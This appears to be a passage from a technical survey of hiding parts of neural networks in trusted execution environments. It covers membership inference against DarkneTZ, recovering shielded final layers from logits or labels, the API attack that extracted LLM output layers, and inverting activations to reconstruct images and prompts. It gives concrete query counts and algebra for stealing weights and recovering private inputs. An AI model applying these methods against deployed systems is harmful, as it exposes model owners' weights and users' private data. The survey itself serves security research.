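| What the attacker uses | Attack accuracy from activations | Attack accuracy from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second-to-last layer | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third-to-last layer | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth-to-last layer | – | 72.6% |
| These layers combined | 74.6% | 75.15% |

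The last layer leaks the most, but only by half a percentage point. If a TEE hides it, the attacker cannot compute exact gradients for the earlier layers, because computing them requires the hidden weights. The attacker can still read the second-to-last layer's activation, which alone gave 74.1% accuracy. On these figures, shielding AlexNet's last layer should lower the attack's accuracy by about one point.

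Losing access to gradients would weaken the attack more on some other networks. On DenseNet, a deeper classifier, the attack was 74.3% accurate using gradients and 67.7% accurate using activations and outputs. On a dataset of shopping records, the figures were 73.4% and 67.6%. The lower figures are still well above chance.

### How DarkneTZ hides the last layers

The company trains its network on its own servers and chooses a cut after layer $l$. Mo and colleagues expect the device's manufacturer to install the encrypted layers after the cut, but suggest that the company could also send them later, once the device has proved it is running genuine secure software.

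For each image, the ordinary application computes layers 1 to $l$ and the trusted application computes the rest inside TrustZone. Before returning the output, the trusted application normalises it to limit what it reveals.

The overhead depends mostly on how many layers are shielded. Shielding only the last layer of AlexNet or VGG-7 added about 3% to processor time and power use when classifying an image. For six larger networks trained on ImageNet, the increases were below 2%. Filling the secure memory with as many layers as possible made a single classification take up to ten times as much processor time. The researchers attribute much of this increase to starting the trusted application and allocating its memory, which later classifications can avoid if the application stays loaded.

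Even one layer can use most of the available memory. An output layer for 1,000 classes took up 4 MiB, which fit easily in the 14 MiB available on the team's main test board but was close to the 5 MiB limit on another.

To hide the model's scores, the shielded "last layer" has to include the weights that produce the logits. In the timing tests on AlexNet and VGG-7, the smallest shielded part contained no weights. It consisted of the loss calculation and the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. Shielding only these would leave the logits in normal memory, where an attacker could read them and compute the probabilities.

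### The privacy tests

Mo and colleagues ran Nasr and colleagues' attack on AlexNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-110, each trained on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They report precision, the share of examples the attacker calls members that really are members. Half of the test examples were members, so calling every example a member would give 50% precision.

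The last column below, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the precision of an attacker who sees only labels and guesses that every image the network classifies correctly was in the training set.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Attack precision, nothing shielded | Attack precision, DarkneTZ | Precision from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
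| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% | 53.4% |

Shielding only the last layer reduced the membership inference attack's precision to about 50%. Shielding the first layers instead hardly changed its precision. These results are the main evidence for shielding the final layers against membership inference.

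DarkneTZ's result is hard to reconcile with the layer-by-layer results above. Both teams took their CIFAR-100 AlexNet from the same public collection of trained models. Nasr and colleagues inferred membership with 74.1% accuracy from the activation of the second-to-last layer, which DarkneTZ leaves exposed, yet Mo and colleagues found that an attacker with the exposed activations did no better than chance. Nasr and colleagues measured accuracy and Mo and colleagues measured precision, but this can't explain the gap, because an attack with 74.1% accuracy must have a precision of at least 66% when half of the examples are members.

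The attack model may have trained badly without the final layer. When Mo and colleagues tested shielding the final layers, they also withheld the network's outputs from the attacker. That makes the attacker weaker than a real device owner, who would see at least the label.

Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024) found a smaller benefit when they retested DarkneTZ's placement in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*. They used gradients to attack three networks trained on CIFAR-100. Shielding reduced attack accuracy from 88.0% to 65.1% on AlexNet, from 77.9% to 72.4% on VGG-16, and from 85.0% to 60.6% on ResNet-20. Their attacker may have been somewhat too strong, because a device that only classifies images doesn't produce gradients, and an attacker without the final layers could only estimate them. But even exact gradients would not have helped if the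 exposed layers held no membership information.

### What the labels give away

In another test, Mo and colleagues protected only the network's output and let the attacker access all the other layers. The attack's precision again fell to about 50%, whether the device released the top class, the top five or all the classes with their confidence scores. If this result is right, DarkneTZ's benefit may come mainly from controlling the output, and hiding the last layer's weights matters because it stops the attacker from recomputing the scores.

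The result for all the classes is surprising, because Nasr and colleagues got 74.2% accuracy on AlexNet from its confidence scores alone. Mo and colleagues don't say exactly how they normalised the scores. Elsewhere they describe the same option as releasing the classes' ranks, which would reveal less than the scores.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) shows why results like this can be misleading. Some defences make existing attacks fail by altering a network's confidence scores, but leave its labels the same. The paper calls this confidence masking, and it cannot stop an attacker who uses only the labels.

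The simplest such attack is the one in the last column of the table, known as the gap attack. When half the candidates are members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training examples} - \text{accuracy on new examples}}{2}$$

For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the gap attack's accuracy is $0.5 + (0.970 - 0.439)/2$, or about 77%. The attacker needs the correct label and one query for each candidate, but no access to the network's internals. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap attack is within 1.2 percentage points of the precision that Mo and colleagues' attack reached when no layers were shielded.

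Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend using the gap attack to check any defence. If a more elaborate attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably disrupted the elaborate attack without removing the membership information. DarkneTZ clearly fails this check on AlexNet, where the more elaborate attack has 51.1% precision and the gap attack has 68.8%.

The stronger attack measures how far the attacker has to alter an example before its label changes. Networks tend to be more robust around their training examples, so a large distance suggests that the example was in the training set. For a linear two-class model with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the confidence is $\sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The distance from $x$ to the class boundary is $|w^{\top}x + b|/\lVert w \rVert$, so an attacker who knows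 this distance and the label knows as much as one who knows the confidence. For a deep network, this relationship is only approximate. To estimate the distance, the attacker starts from an altered image with a different label and moves it along the boundary towards the original, checking the label at each step.

On a CIFAR-100 network trained on 30,000 images, this attack was 88.0% accurate, almost the same as the 88.1% of an attack that used all the confidence scores. The gap attack reached 83.5%. On CIFAR-10, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per example to match the best attack that used scores. That many queries could be expensive against a commercial cloud service, but a phone's owner can run its network as often as they like unless the trusted application limits them.

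Newer attacks need fewer queries. *OSLO* (2024) introduces a label-only attack that uses one query per example. It also criticises earlier label-only attacks for finding few members when the attacker can tolerate only a few false positives, a weakness that average accuracy does not show.

Attacks that use a network's internal representations have also improved. In *LeakBoost* (2026), the attacker uses these representations to construct a new image for each candidate, then passes that image to an existing membership detector, which works much better on the new images than on the originals. The method assumes access to the whole network, so its results don't directly apply to a shielded one. But they suggest that only reading the exposed activations, as in the DarkneTZ tests, may underestimate how much those layers leak.

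Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only two defences consistently reduced label-only attacks: differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example can affect the network much, and a strong penalty on large weights. Both lowered accuracy considerably, although private training lowered it less when it started from a public network.

They also tested networks in which they trained only a new last layer on top of a pretrained network. None of their attacks beat the gap attack on these networks. This is the best case for shielding the final layer, because the exposed layers are identical to the public ones and contain nothing about the private training set, so information about it can leak only through the network's answers.

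### Rebuilding the hidden layer from its answers

Hiding the last layer's weights only helps for as long as the attacker can't work them out. Suppose a company fine-tunes ResNet18, a common image classifier, to recognise ten classes and shields only its final layer. The exposed part turns each image into 512 numbers, the features $h$. The hidden layer computes ten logits,

$$z = Wh + b$$

where $W$ has $10 \times 512 = 5{,}120$ weights and $b$ has 10 biases. That makes 5,130 unknown numbers, or about 0.05% of the network.

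If the device releases logits, recovering them is a matter of solving linear equations. Each class has 513 unknowns (512 weights and a bias), and each query gives one equation for every class. The attacker runs 513 images through the exposed layers, writes each image's features as a row with a 1 at the end, and stacks the rows into a matrix $H$ with 513 rows and 513 columns. The logits from the same queries form a matrix $Z$ with 513 rows and 10 columns. As long as the rows of $H$ are linearly independent,

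$$\begin{pmatrix} W^{\top} \\ b^{\top} \end{pmatrix} = H^{-1}Z$$

gives every hidden number. If the device rounds its logits, the attacker can use more queries and find the best fit.

An attacker who controls the shared buffer can recover $W$ and $b$ without any images. Sending 512 zeros returns $b$. Sending a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere returns $b$ plus column $i$ of $W$. After 513 queries, the attacker has the complete network and can run the white-box membership attack as if there were no shield.

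Releasing all ten probabilities instead of logits hardly helps, because $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. From these differences the attacker can recover the layer except for an amount added equally to all ten logits, which doesn't change the probabilities.

Labels are much less informative. If the device answers "class 3", the attacker learns only that the third logit was the largest. One answer out of ten carries at most about 3.3 bits, so 500 answers carry at most 1,660 bits, less than one bit for every three hidden numbers. The attacker can't recover the layer exactly from so little, but doesn't need to, because they can record the features and label for each query and train a new ten-class linear classifier on them. The exposed layers already largely separate the classes, so this classifier may need few examples.

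*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on language models with a public encoder (the part that turns text into features) and one private classification layer. It reports that when the company that built the model had left the encoder unchanged, a small number of ordinary-looking queries was enough to make a very faithful copy of the model. Fine-tuning the encoder made the attack harder because the attacker no longer knew the features. Shielding only the last layer removes that obstacle, since a device owner can read even a fine-tuned encoder.

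With more queries, an attacker can also use labels to recover the ResNet18 layer almost exactly. By writing features into the buffer, the attacker can search between a point labelled 1 and a point labelled 2 for the place where the label changes. The two logits are equal there, which gives a linear equation in the differences between their weights. Each pair of classes needs 512 such points to determine these differences up to scale. Comparing class 1 with each of the other nine, and halving the interval 20 times to find each point, takes $9 \times 512 \times 20$, or about 92,000 queries. A few more points on the boundaries between the other classes fix the relative scales. Each query runs only the small final layer, so this could be quick on a device the attacker owns. The trusted application could prevent the attack by limiting queries or by refusing features that didn't come from a real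 image, but it would be difficult to check where features came from without running the earlier layers itself.

### Recovering a language model's output layer through an API

Attackers have recovered final layers even when they could see nothing inside the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial language models through the APIs that customers use to send queries.

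A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden state of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of $l$ tokens. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In LLaMA-7B, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000, so every list of logits is a linear combination of the same 4,096 columns of $W$.

The attacker sends more than $h$ random prompts and puts the resulting lists of logits into a matrix $Q$. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that factorises a matrix as $Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and shows how many independent directions it contains. The number of large values in $\Sigma$ is the size of the hidden state. Moreover, after dropping the negligible values,

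$$U\Sigma = WG$$

for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$, so the attacker has the output layer up to a linear transformation.

The attack found the hidden size to within one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 dimensions instead of the nominal 768, because the model effectively uses only 757. After the team allowed for $G$, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

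The commercial APIs gave log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users add a bias to chosen tokens. An attacker can use the bias to push different tokens into the visible list, then subtract the bias to reconstruct the full set of logits. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole output layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full output layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

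The attack is easier on a split device because the attacker can read the hidden states, so there is no unknown $G$. If LLaMA-7B ran on a device that shielded only the output layer and released logits, 4,096 independent hidden states would be enough to solve for all 131 million of that layer's weights, up to rounding error.

Shielding more than the last matrix makes the attacker's algebra much harder because the hidden part then includes non-linear steps, but attacks on these larger hidden parts are advancing too. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) covers the recovery of a complete transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, by an attacker who chooses the input vectors and reads only the last token's output vector. The owner of a device that runs a partly shielded model would have this kind of access to a single shielded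 block in the middle of the model. The attack would not apply directly to a block at the end if the device released only tokens, because the owner would not see that block's output vector.

### Shielding more of the final layers

Later systems have tried to fit more of the network's final layers into the same small memory. Yang and colleagues split each convolution into pieces, a method they call depth-wise partitioning. To compute one channel of a layer's output, the trusted application loads as many input channels and their weights as will fit, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total, and repeats with the next group. This let them run the last three layers of each test network in TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer.

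With three layers shielded, the accuracy of the gradient attack on CIFAR-100 was 59.2% for AlexNet, 66.9% for VGG-16 and 49.7% for ResNet-20. All three were lower than with DarkneTZ's placement, but only ResNet-20's fell to chance, and shielding more than three layers brought no further benefit. The extra protection also increased the time per image, from 4.65 to 13.06 seconds for AlexNet and from 4.19 to 5.30 seconds for ResNet-20, which has much lighter final layers.

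Yang and colleagues recognised that hiding layers does not protect the network's output. An attacker who had the confidence scores and could practise on a network of the same design inferred membership with 87–94% accuracy. The team therefore rounded the network's weights to 8-bit integers and chose the rounding of the last layer to make a simulated membership attack perform poorly. This lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point. The same attack's accuracy fell to 69.9% on AlexNet, but only to 84.5% on VGG-16 and 88.9% on ResNet-20. They did not test label-only attacks, which may be less affected because the rounding changes few of the network's predicted labels.

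*SelTZ* (2024) keeps only some of each protected layer's weights in TrustZone. The normal and secure worlds each compute part of the layer, and the trusted application adds the parts together and keeps the sensitive activations in secure memory. For AlexNet, this needed 2.80 MB of secure memory, compared with 7.46 MB for DarkneTZ, which could fit only the last four layers. On CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell from between 91.0% and 94.8% to about 50%.

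The attack in these tests used only activations, with an attack model trained in advance. Keeping a random tenth of ResNet-20's weights in TrustZone was enough to defeat it. The shield may have worked because it made the activations differ from those the attack model was trained on. If so, an attacker who retrained the model on the altered activations could do better. As with DarkneTZ, the attacker did not use the labels.

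## Shielding the early layers to protect the user's input

Designers who shield the early layers usually want to hide a user's photograph or message from the host of a remote machine. DarkneTZ, by contrast, defends against the device's owner. The host can still read the activation that leaves the TEE, so the input is safe only if nobody can reconstruct it from that activation. The early designs did little to test this assumption, and later attacks have recovered recognisable images from much deeper layers. With language models, an attacker who knows the weights can often recover the exact prompt.

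### How the input enters the enclave

Three designs from 2018 to 2020 run on servers with Intel's SGX. At the time, an SGX enclave had 128 MB of protected memory and could not use a GPU securely.

*YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), also titled *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning*, splits a company's image classifier into three parts: the first layers, the remaining layers, and the list of class names. The company encrypts the first layers and the class names and uploads all three parts to the cloud. It sends the enclave the decryption keys after the enclave proves that it is running the expected code.

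The user encrypts each photograph with a method that also lets the enclave reject data from anyone without the right key. The enclave decrypts the photograph, runs the first layers and releases the activation to the ordinary processor. The processor runs the remaining layers and returns the numbers of the most likely classes. The enclave looks up the class names and encrypts them for the user. The host sees the class numbers but not their names, although this hides little if the company has kept the class order of a public dataset.

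In *Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020), the input is video from a homeowner's security cameras, sent over an encrypted connection to an enclave at a nearby computing provider. Serdab can run the later layers on an ordinary processor or in a second enclave on another machine. With a second enclave, the activation stays encrypted between the two, so the designer can split the network at any layer.

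Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, describe Origami, which also starts with an encrypted input but lets a GPU help with the shielded layers. The enclave adds random noise $r$ to a layer's input $x$ and sends the sum to the GPU. Multiplication by the weights $W$ is linear, so

$$W(x + r) = Wx + Wr$$

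and the enclave can subtract $Wr$, which it has computed in advance, to get the true result. It then applies ReLU itself, because the subtraction would not work after a non-linear step. An earlier system, Slalom, does this for every layer. Origami saves time by stopping after the first few and running the rest on the GPU without noise.

### Turning an activation back into an image

There are two main ways to invert an activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated it as an optimisation problem. Let $\Phi$ be the function that the shielded layers compute and $a$ the activation that the attacker has read. The attacker looks for the image

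$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \Phi(x) - a \rVert^{2} + \lambda R(x)$$

They start from an arbitrary image, run it through $\Phi$, measure how far the result is from $a$, and use the gradient to adjust the pixels. They repeat this until the two activations nearly match.

The term $R(x)$ penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This penalty helps the attacker choose when several images produce the same activation. Suppose a layer adds the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and outputs 1.0. The pixels could be $(0.5, 0.5)$ or $(0.9, 0.1)$. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation is 0 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so the attacker would choose the first. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes how later attacks replaced this simple rule with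 networks trained to produce realistic images.

The other way is to train a decoder, a second network that takes an activation and outputs an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, collected pairs of images $x$ and activations $\Phi(x)$ and trained the decoder $D$ to minimise the average of $\lVert x - D(\Phi(x)) \rVert^{2}$. Training is slow, but afterwards each reconstruction takes one pass through the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough contours from a classifier's higher layers, and even from its class probabilities.

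The host could try to reconstruct a user's input by optimisation, which requires the weights of the shielded layers, or by training a decoder, which requires pairs of inputs and the shielded layers' outputs. Gu and colleagues argue that YerbaBuena prevents the host from getting the weights or the pairs, because it encrypts the early weights and its enclave rejects inputs from anyone without a key. They did not run either attack. If the service is open to the public, the host could sign up as a customer and collect pairs.

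### How the designers chose the cut

Gu and colleagues chose the cut by checking whether a classifier could still recognise the picture in an activation. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which can be displayed as a grey image. They gave every map to a separate classifier and compared its class probabilities, $q$, with those for the original picture, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

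$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The baseline is the divergence for an observer who considers every class equally likely, which was 3.00 in the tests. A cut at a given layer is acceptable if the divergence for even the most revealing map exceeds the baseline at that layer and at every later one.

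The condition on later layers matters in networks with shortcuts. In a 306-layer DenseNet, the lowest divergence fell from 5.24 at layer 4 to 2.27 at layer 5, which gathers the outputs of earlier layers. The first acceptable cut was after layer 21, where the first group of densely connected layers ends.

Elgamal and Nahrstedt used a simpler rule: they considered an activation private once its feature maps were smaller than 20 × 20 pixels. To set this threshold, they showed ten people feature maps from five networks and asked them to name the object. Everyone succeeded above 110 × 110 pixels. Accuracy was slightly lower at 26 to 32 pixels a side and dropped sharply at 12 to 18.

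Of the three teams, only Narra and colleagues chose the cut by running a reconstruction attack. For each layer of VGG-16, they trained a decoder alongside a second network that learned to distinguish its reconstructions from real photographs, which pushed the decoder towards realistic images. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and assumed the attacker could make unlimited queries. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure modelled on human vision, where a score of 0 means two images share no structure.

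| Design | Network | Shielded part | Test of the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YerbaBuena | Darknet Reference, 17 layers | First 4 layers, 21% of the computation | Classifier looks at single feature maps | Divergence above 3.00 after layer 4 |
| YerbaBuena | Extraction, 28 layers | First 3 layers, 11% | Same | Divergence above 3.00 after layer 3 |
| YerbaBuena | DenseNet, 306 layers | First 21 layers, 30% | Same | Divergence above 3.00 after layer 21 |
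| Origami | VGG-16 | First 6 layers (4 convolutions, 2 pooling layers) | Trained decoder | Reconstruction failed at layer 6; SSIM below 0.2 past layer 7 |
| Serdab | GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet | About 80% of the running time | Ten people look at feature maps | Objects hard to name below 20 × 20 pixels |

The slowdown varies a lot. With Serdab's rule, AlexNet and ResNet reached the threshold in less than half of their running time, but GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet spent most of theirs in the slow enclave. This is why Elgamal and Nahrstedt added the second enclave. Origami ran VGG-19 about 15 times as fast as an enclave working alone, compared with 11 times for Slalom. It still took about eight times as long as an unprotected GPU.

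The tests for YerbaBuena and Serdab provide little evidence about resistance to inversion, because they check whether a single feature map looks like the original, and an attacker can combine all the maps. A layer with 512 maps of 14 × 14 pixels passes Serdab's test, yet it outputs 100,352 numbers, about two-thirds as many as a 224 × 224 colour photograph contains.

Origami's test is much better, but one of its results shows how hard it is to interpret a failed attack. The decoder could not reconstruct photographs from layer 3, a pooling layer that shrinks the feature maps, but succeeded at layer 4. Narra and colleagues suggest that layer 4 recovers spatial relationships that pooling had removed. However, layer 4 computes its output entirely from layer 3's, so any information about the photograph at layer 4 must already have been present at layer 3, in a form that the decoder failed to use.

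If the enclave shields only the first three layers, an attacker could run layer 4 on their output and invert the result. Narra and colleagues therefore check the next two layers before accepting a cut. But their decoder's failure to reconstruct the input at layer 6 may also reflect the decoder's own limits.

### Whether depth hides an image

*Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) reports reconstructing recognisable images from a ResNet-18's intermediate output after seven blocks, which contain 15 convolutional layers. In a standard ResNet-18 with 224 × 224 inputs, the feature maps at that point are 7 × 7 pixels, far below Serdab's threshold. The attack inverts the network a few layers at a time. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), the attack needs the early layers' weights and stored normalisation statistics, but no example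 images.

Reconstructions from deeper layers were generally blurrier and less detailed, although adding a layer sometimes improved them. A blurred reconstruction may hide a car's number plate but still show that the picture contains a car.

Newer attacks use image generators to fill in details missing from the activation. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) searches the images a diffusion model can produce for one that matches the activation. It reconstructed high-quality images from deep layers of a vision foundation model, a large general-purpose image network, and clearly outperformed earlier attacks. A generator can invent plausible details, so a sharp reconstruction may not be accurate in every respect. Still, these results make it difficult to name a depth at which an image classifier's activations become safe.

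### Recovering text from a language model's hidden states

Exact recovery is easier for text because text consists of tokens from a fixed list. The attacker only needs to estimate the numbers in the input well enough to identify the right token.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. Their theorem covers the usual kind of language model, in which each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance

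$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^{2}$$

This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such functions are very smooth, and each is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. They construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. They then show that ordinary training can't move randomly initialised weights into the measure-zero set.

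The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the researchers also looked in real models for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same internal state. They found none in about 5 billion pairs of prompts. The smallest distance between two states usually grew with depth, so by this measure prompts are easier to tell apart in deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.620 in the last.

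Different prompts have different states, but an attacker still needs an efficient way to find the prompt from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for this, SIPIT, which assumes the attacker knows the weights and has the hidden state at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one gives a matching state. They keep that token and repeat the search for each later position. With a vocabulary of 128,000, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 2.56 million trials, compared with $128{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts.

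SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 10-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. Running time rose only slightly with layer depth.

The assumption that an attacker sees the states at all positions is realistic for a split model, because the exposed layers need those states to process the prompt. An attacker could in principle recover the input from the last state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave a method for this to future work. The result also depends on the input being text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a search over arbitrary numerical inputs may find one that gives the right output but looks nothing like the original.

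Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested practical attacks at different depths in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. When the attacker knows the weights, their method uses the same optimisation as for images, but searches for embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent input tokens) and then picks the nearest real token for each. In deep layers, the gradients became too large for this to work. The researchers solved this by building each embedding from a small set of basis vectors and adjusting only how much of each vector to use.

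The table gives their results for a 32-layer Llama-2 model and prompts of up to 63 tokens. The token score (F1) runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and wrong tokens.

| Layer the attacker reads | Token score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

An enclave that holds only the first two layers would therefore offer almost no protection against this attacker. Recovery from deeper layers was less accurate, but still exposed much of the text. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token score of 86.9. Many of the errors were harmless to the attacker, such as "boyfriend" in place of "friend".

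Attacks on the last layer have since improved. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports an attack that recovers 73% of prompts exactly with its basic settings and 96% with slower ones, again assuming that the attacker knows the model's weights. The models and prompts differ from those of Dong and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the 4% in the table is due more to a weak attack than to any protection from the layer itself.

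An attacker can recover prompts without interfering with the service. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a server that follows the protocol correctly and does this using only the activations it receives. Some split systems keep both the first and last layers away from the server, so that it receives neither the prompt nor the answer. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) presents an attack that reconstructs both from the hidden states sent to and from the server.

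Adding noise to the activations can make the user's input harder to recover, but it also makes the inputs to the later layers less accurate. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including noise and coarser rounding, and found that none stopped their attacks on unknown weights without badly damaging the model's answers.

### When the early weights are secret

Most of these attacks use the exact weights of the early layers, which an enclave can hide. Hiding them is a real obstacle if the company trained its model from scratch, but if it fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can use the public model's early layers instead. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* calls this kind of attack query-free because the attacker approximates the hidden layers without sending them any inputs.

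How well this works depends on how much fine-tuning changed those layers. If the company froze them, the attacker has an exact copy. Early layers often stay closer to the ancestor than later ones, though they didn't in the clip-art network.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They used the public Llama-3-8B to attack a medical model that someone else had fine-tuned from it, working from the hidden states at the medical model's middle layer. In one version of the attack, they first trained their copy of Llama-3-8B to imitate the medical model's hidden states on about 9,500 general prompts.

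| Weights the attacker uses | Token score, mental-health prompts | Token score, coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights (Llama-3 attacked with its own weights) | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| Public ancestor, trained to imitate the victim | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Public ancestor, unchanged | 32.1 | 18.6 |

Secrecy therefore helped considerably against optimisation. These tests used the middle layer, where the differences from 16 fine-tuned layers had accumulated. If the enclave had room for only two or three layers, the attacker's substitute would probably be much closer, but Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

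Decoders seem to tolerate the mismatch better. Dong and colleagues trained one on hidden states from Llama-3.1 and applied it to the closely related Llama-3, where it reached token scores of up to 78.6 on one dataset and 40.6 on another. A host could prepare such a decoder using public models, without accessing the enclave.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, arguing that activations after two or three layers are so close to token embeddings that reconstructing the input is trivial. They also argue that an attacker can use linear regression to map an unknown model's states onto those of a public model. They didn't test either claim, but the first fits the layer-2 result in Llama-2.

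### Why this placement does little against model stealing

YerbaBuena, Origami and Serdab shield the early layers to protect inputs, which leaves most of the model exposed. In a fine-tuned image classifier, an attacker can copy the new final layer and replace the few shielded layers with similar ones from the public model it was fine-tuned from. Zhang and colleagues could therefore steal models that used Serdab's placement almost as successfully as unshielded ones.

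A model adapted to an unusual sensor, such as a thermal camera, may be an exception. Shielding the early layers is also a poor defense against membership inference, because it leaves the final layers and the logits exposed.

If the attacker is the device's user, there is usually no input to hide, because the attacker takes the photographs. YerbaBuena's check on who sent an input also fails, because the attacker is a legitimate user and can collect as many pairs of photographs and activations as they like.

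## Shielding intermediate layers, chosen at random or by a search

Shielding only one end of a network leaves a long run of layers in ordinary memory. An attacker can copy these and replace the few missing layers with public ones. A designer might instead shield randomly chosen layers throughout the network, so that the exposed layers form short runs and an attacker can't prepare substitutes for the shielded ones in advance. SOTER and AegisDNN are the usual examples of this approach, but neither is good evidence for it, because SOTER relies mostly on multiplying the exposed weights by secret numbers and AegisDNN addresses a different threat.

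### How SOTER divides a network

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that ships its model to a device with an SGX enclave and an ordinary GPU. The attacker controls everything outside the enclave and may try to steal the weights or tamper with the results.

SOTER works on operators, which are single steps such as a convolution or a ReLU. It can move an operator $F$ to the GPU if multiplying the input by a number $\mu$ multiplies the output by the same number:

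$$F(\mu X) = \mu F(X)$$

Convolutions and fully connected layers without biases have this property, as do pooling and, for positive $\mu$, ReLU. Sigmoid does not, so it stays in the enclave. The network's first two operators also stay there. By default, each remaining operator with this property has an 80% chance of going to the GPU.

Before moving an operator to the GPU, the enclave multiplies all the operator's weights by a random secret number, which Shen and colleagues call a blinding coin. If the GPU runs two operators in a row with coins 4 and 5, the result is 20 times too large, so the enclave divides it by 20.

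The operators inside the enclave need coins too. Suppose an exposed layer with coin 3 outputs 6. The enclave divides this by 3 to get 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If it sent 2 back to the GPU, an attacker could divide 6 by 2 and get the coin. The enclave therefore multiplies its result by another coin, say 5, and returns 10. The attacker then learns only the ratio of the two coins.

To detect tampering, SOTER's enclave prepares ten random inputs for each exposed operator and computes the correct outputs in advance. During use, it adds random multiples of these inputs together, sends the result to the GPU as a new test input alongside the real data, and checks the answer against the same combination of stored outputs. In a test that altered the exposed weights at random 10,000 times, SOTER detected every case, 99.9% of them within ten test inputs.

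The method works for linear operators but not for ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$ whereas $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. A device owner could probably also pick out the tests by submitting the same photograph twice, since only the test input would change.

### How much SOTER shields, and its theft test

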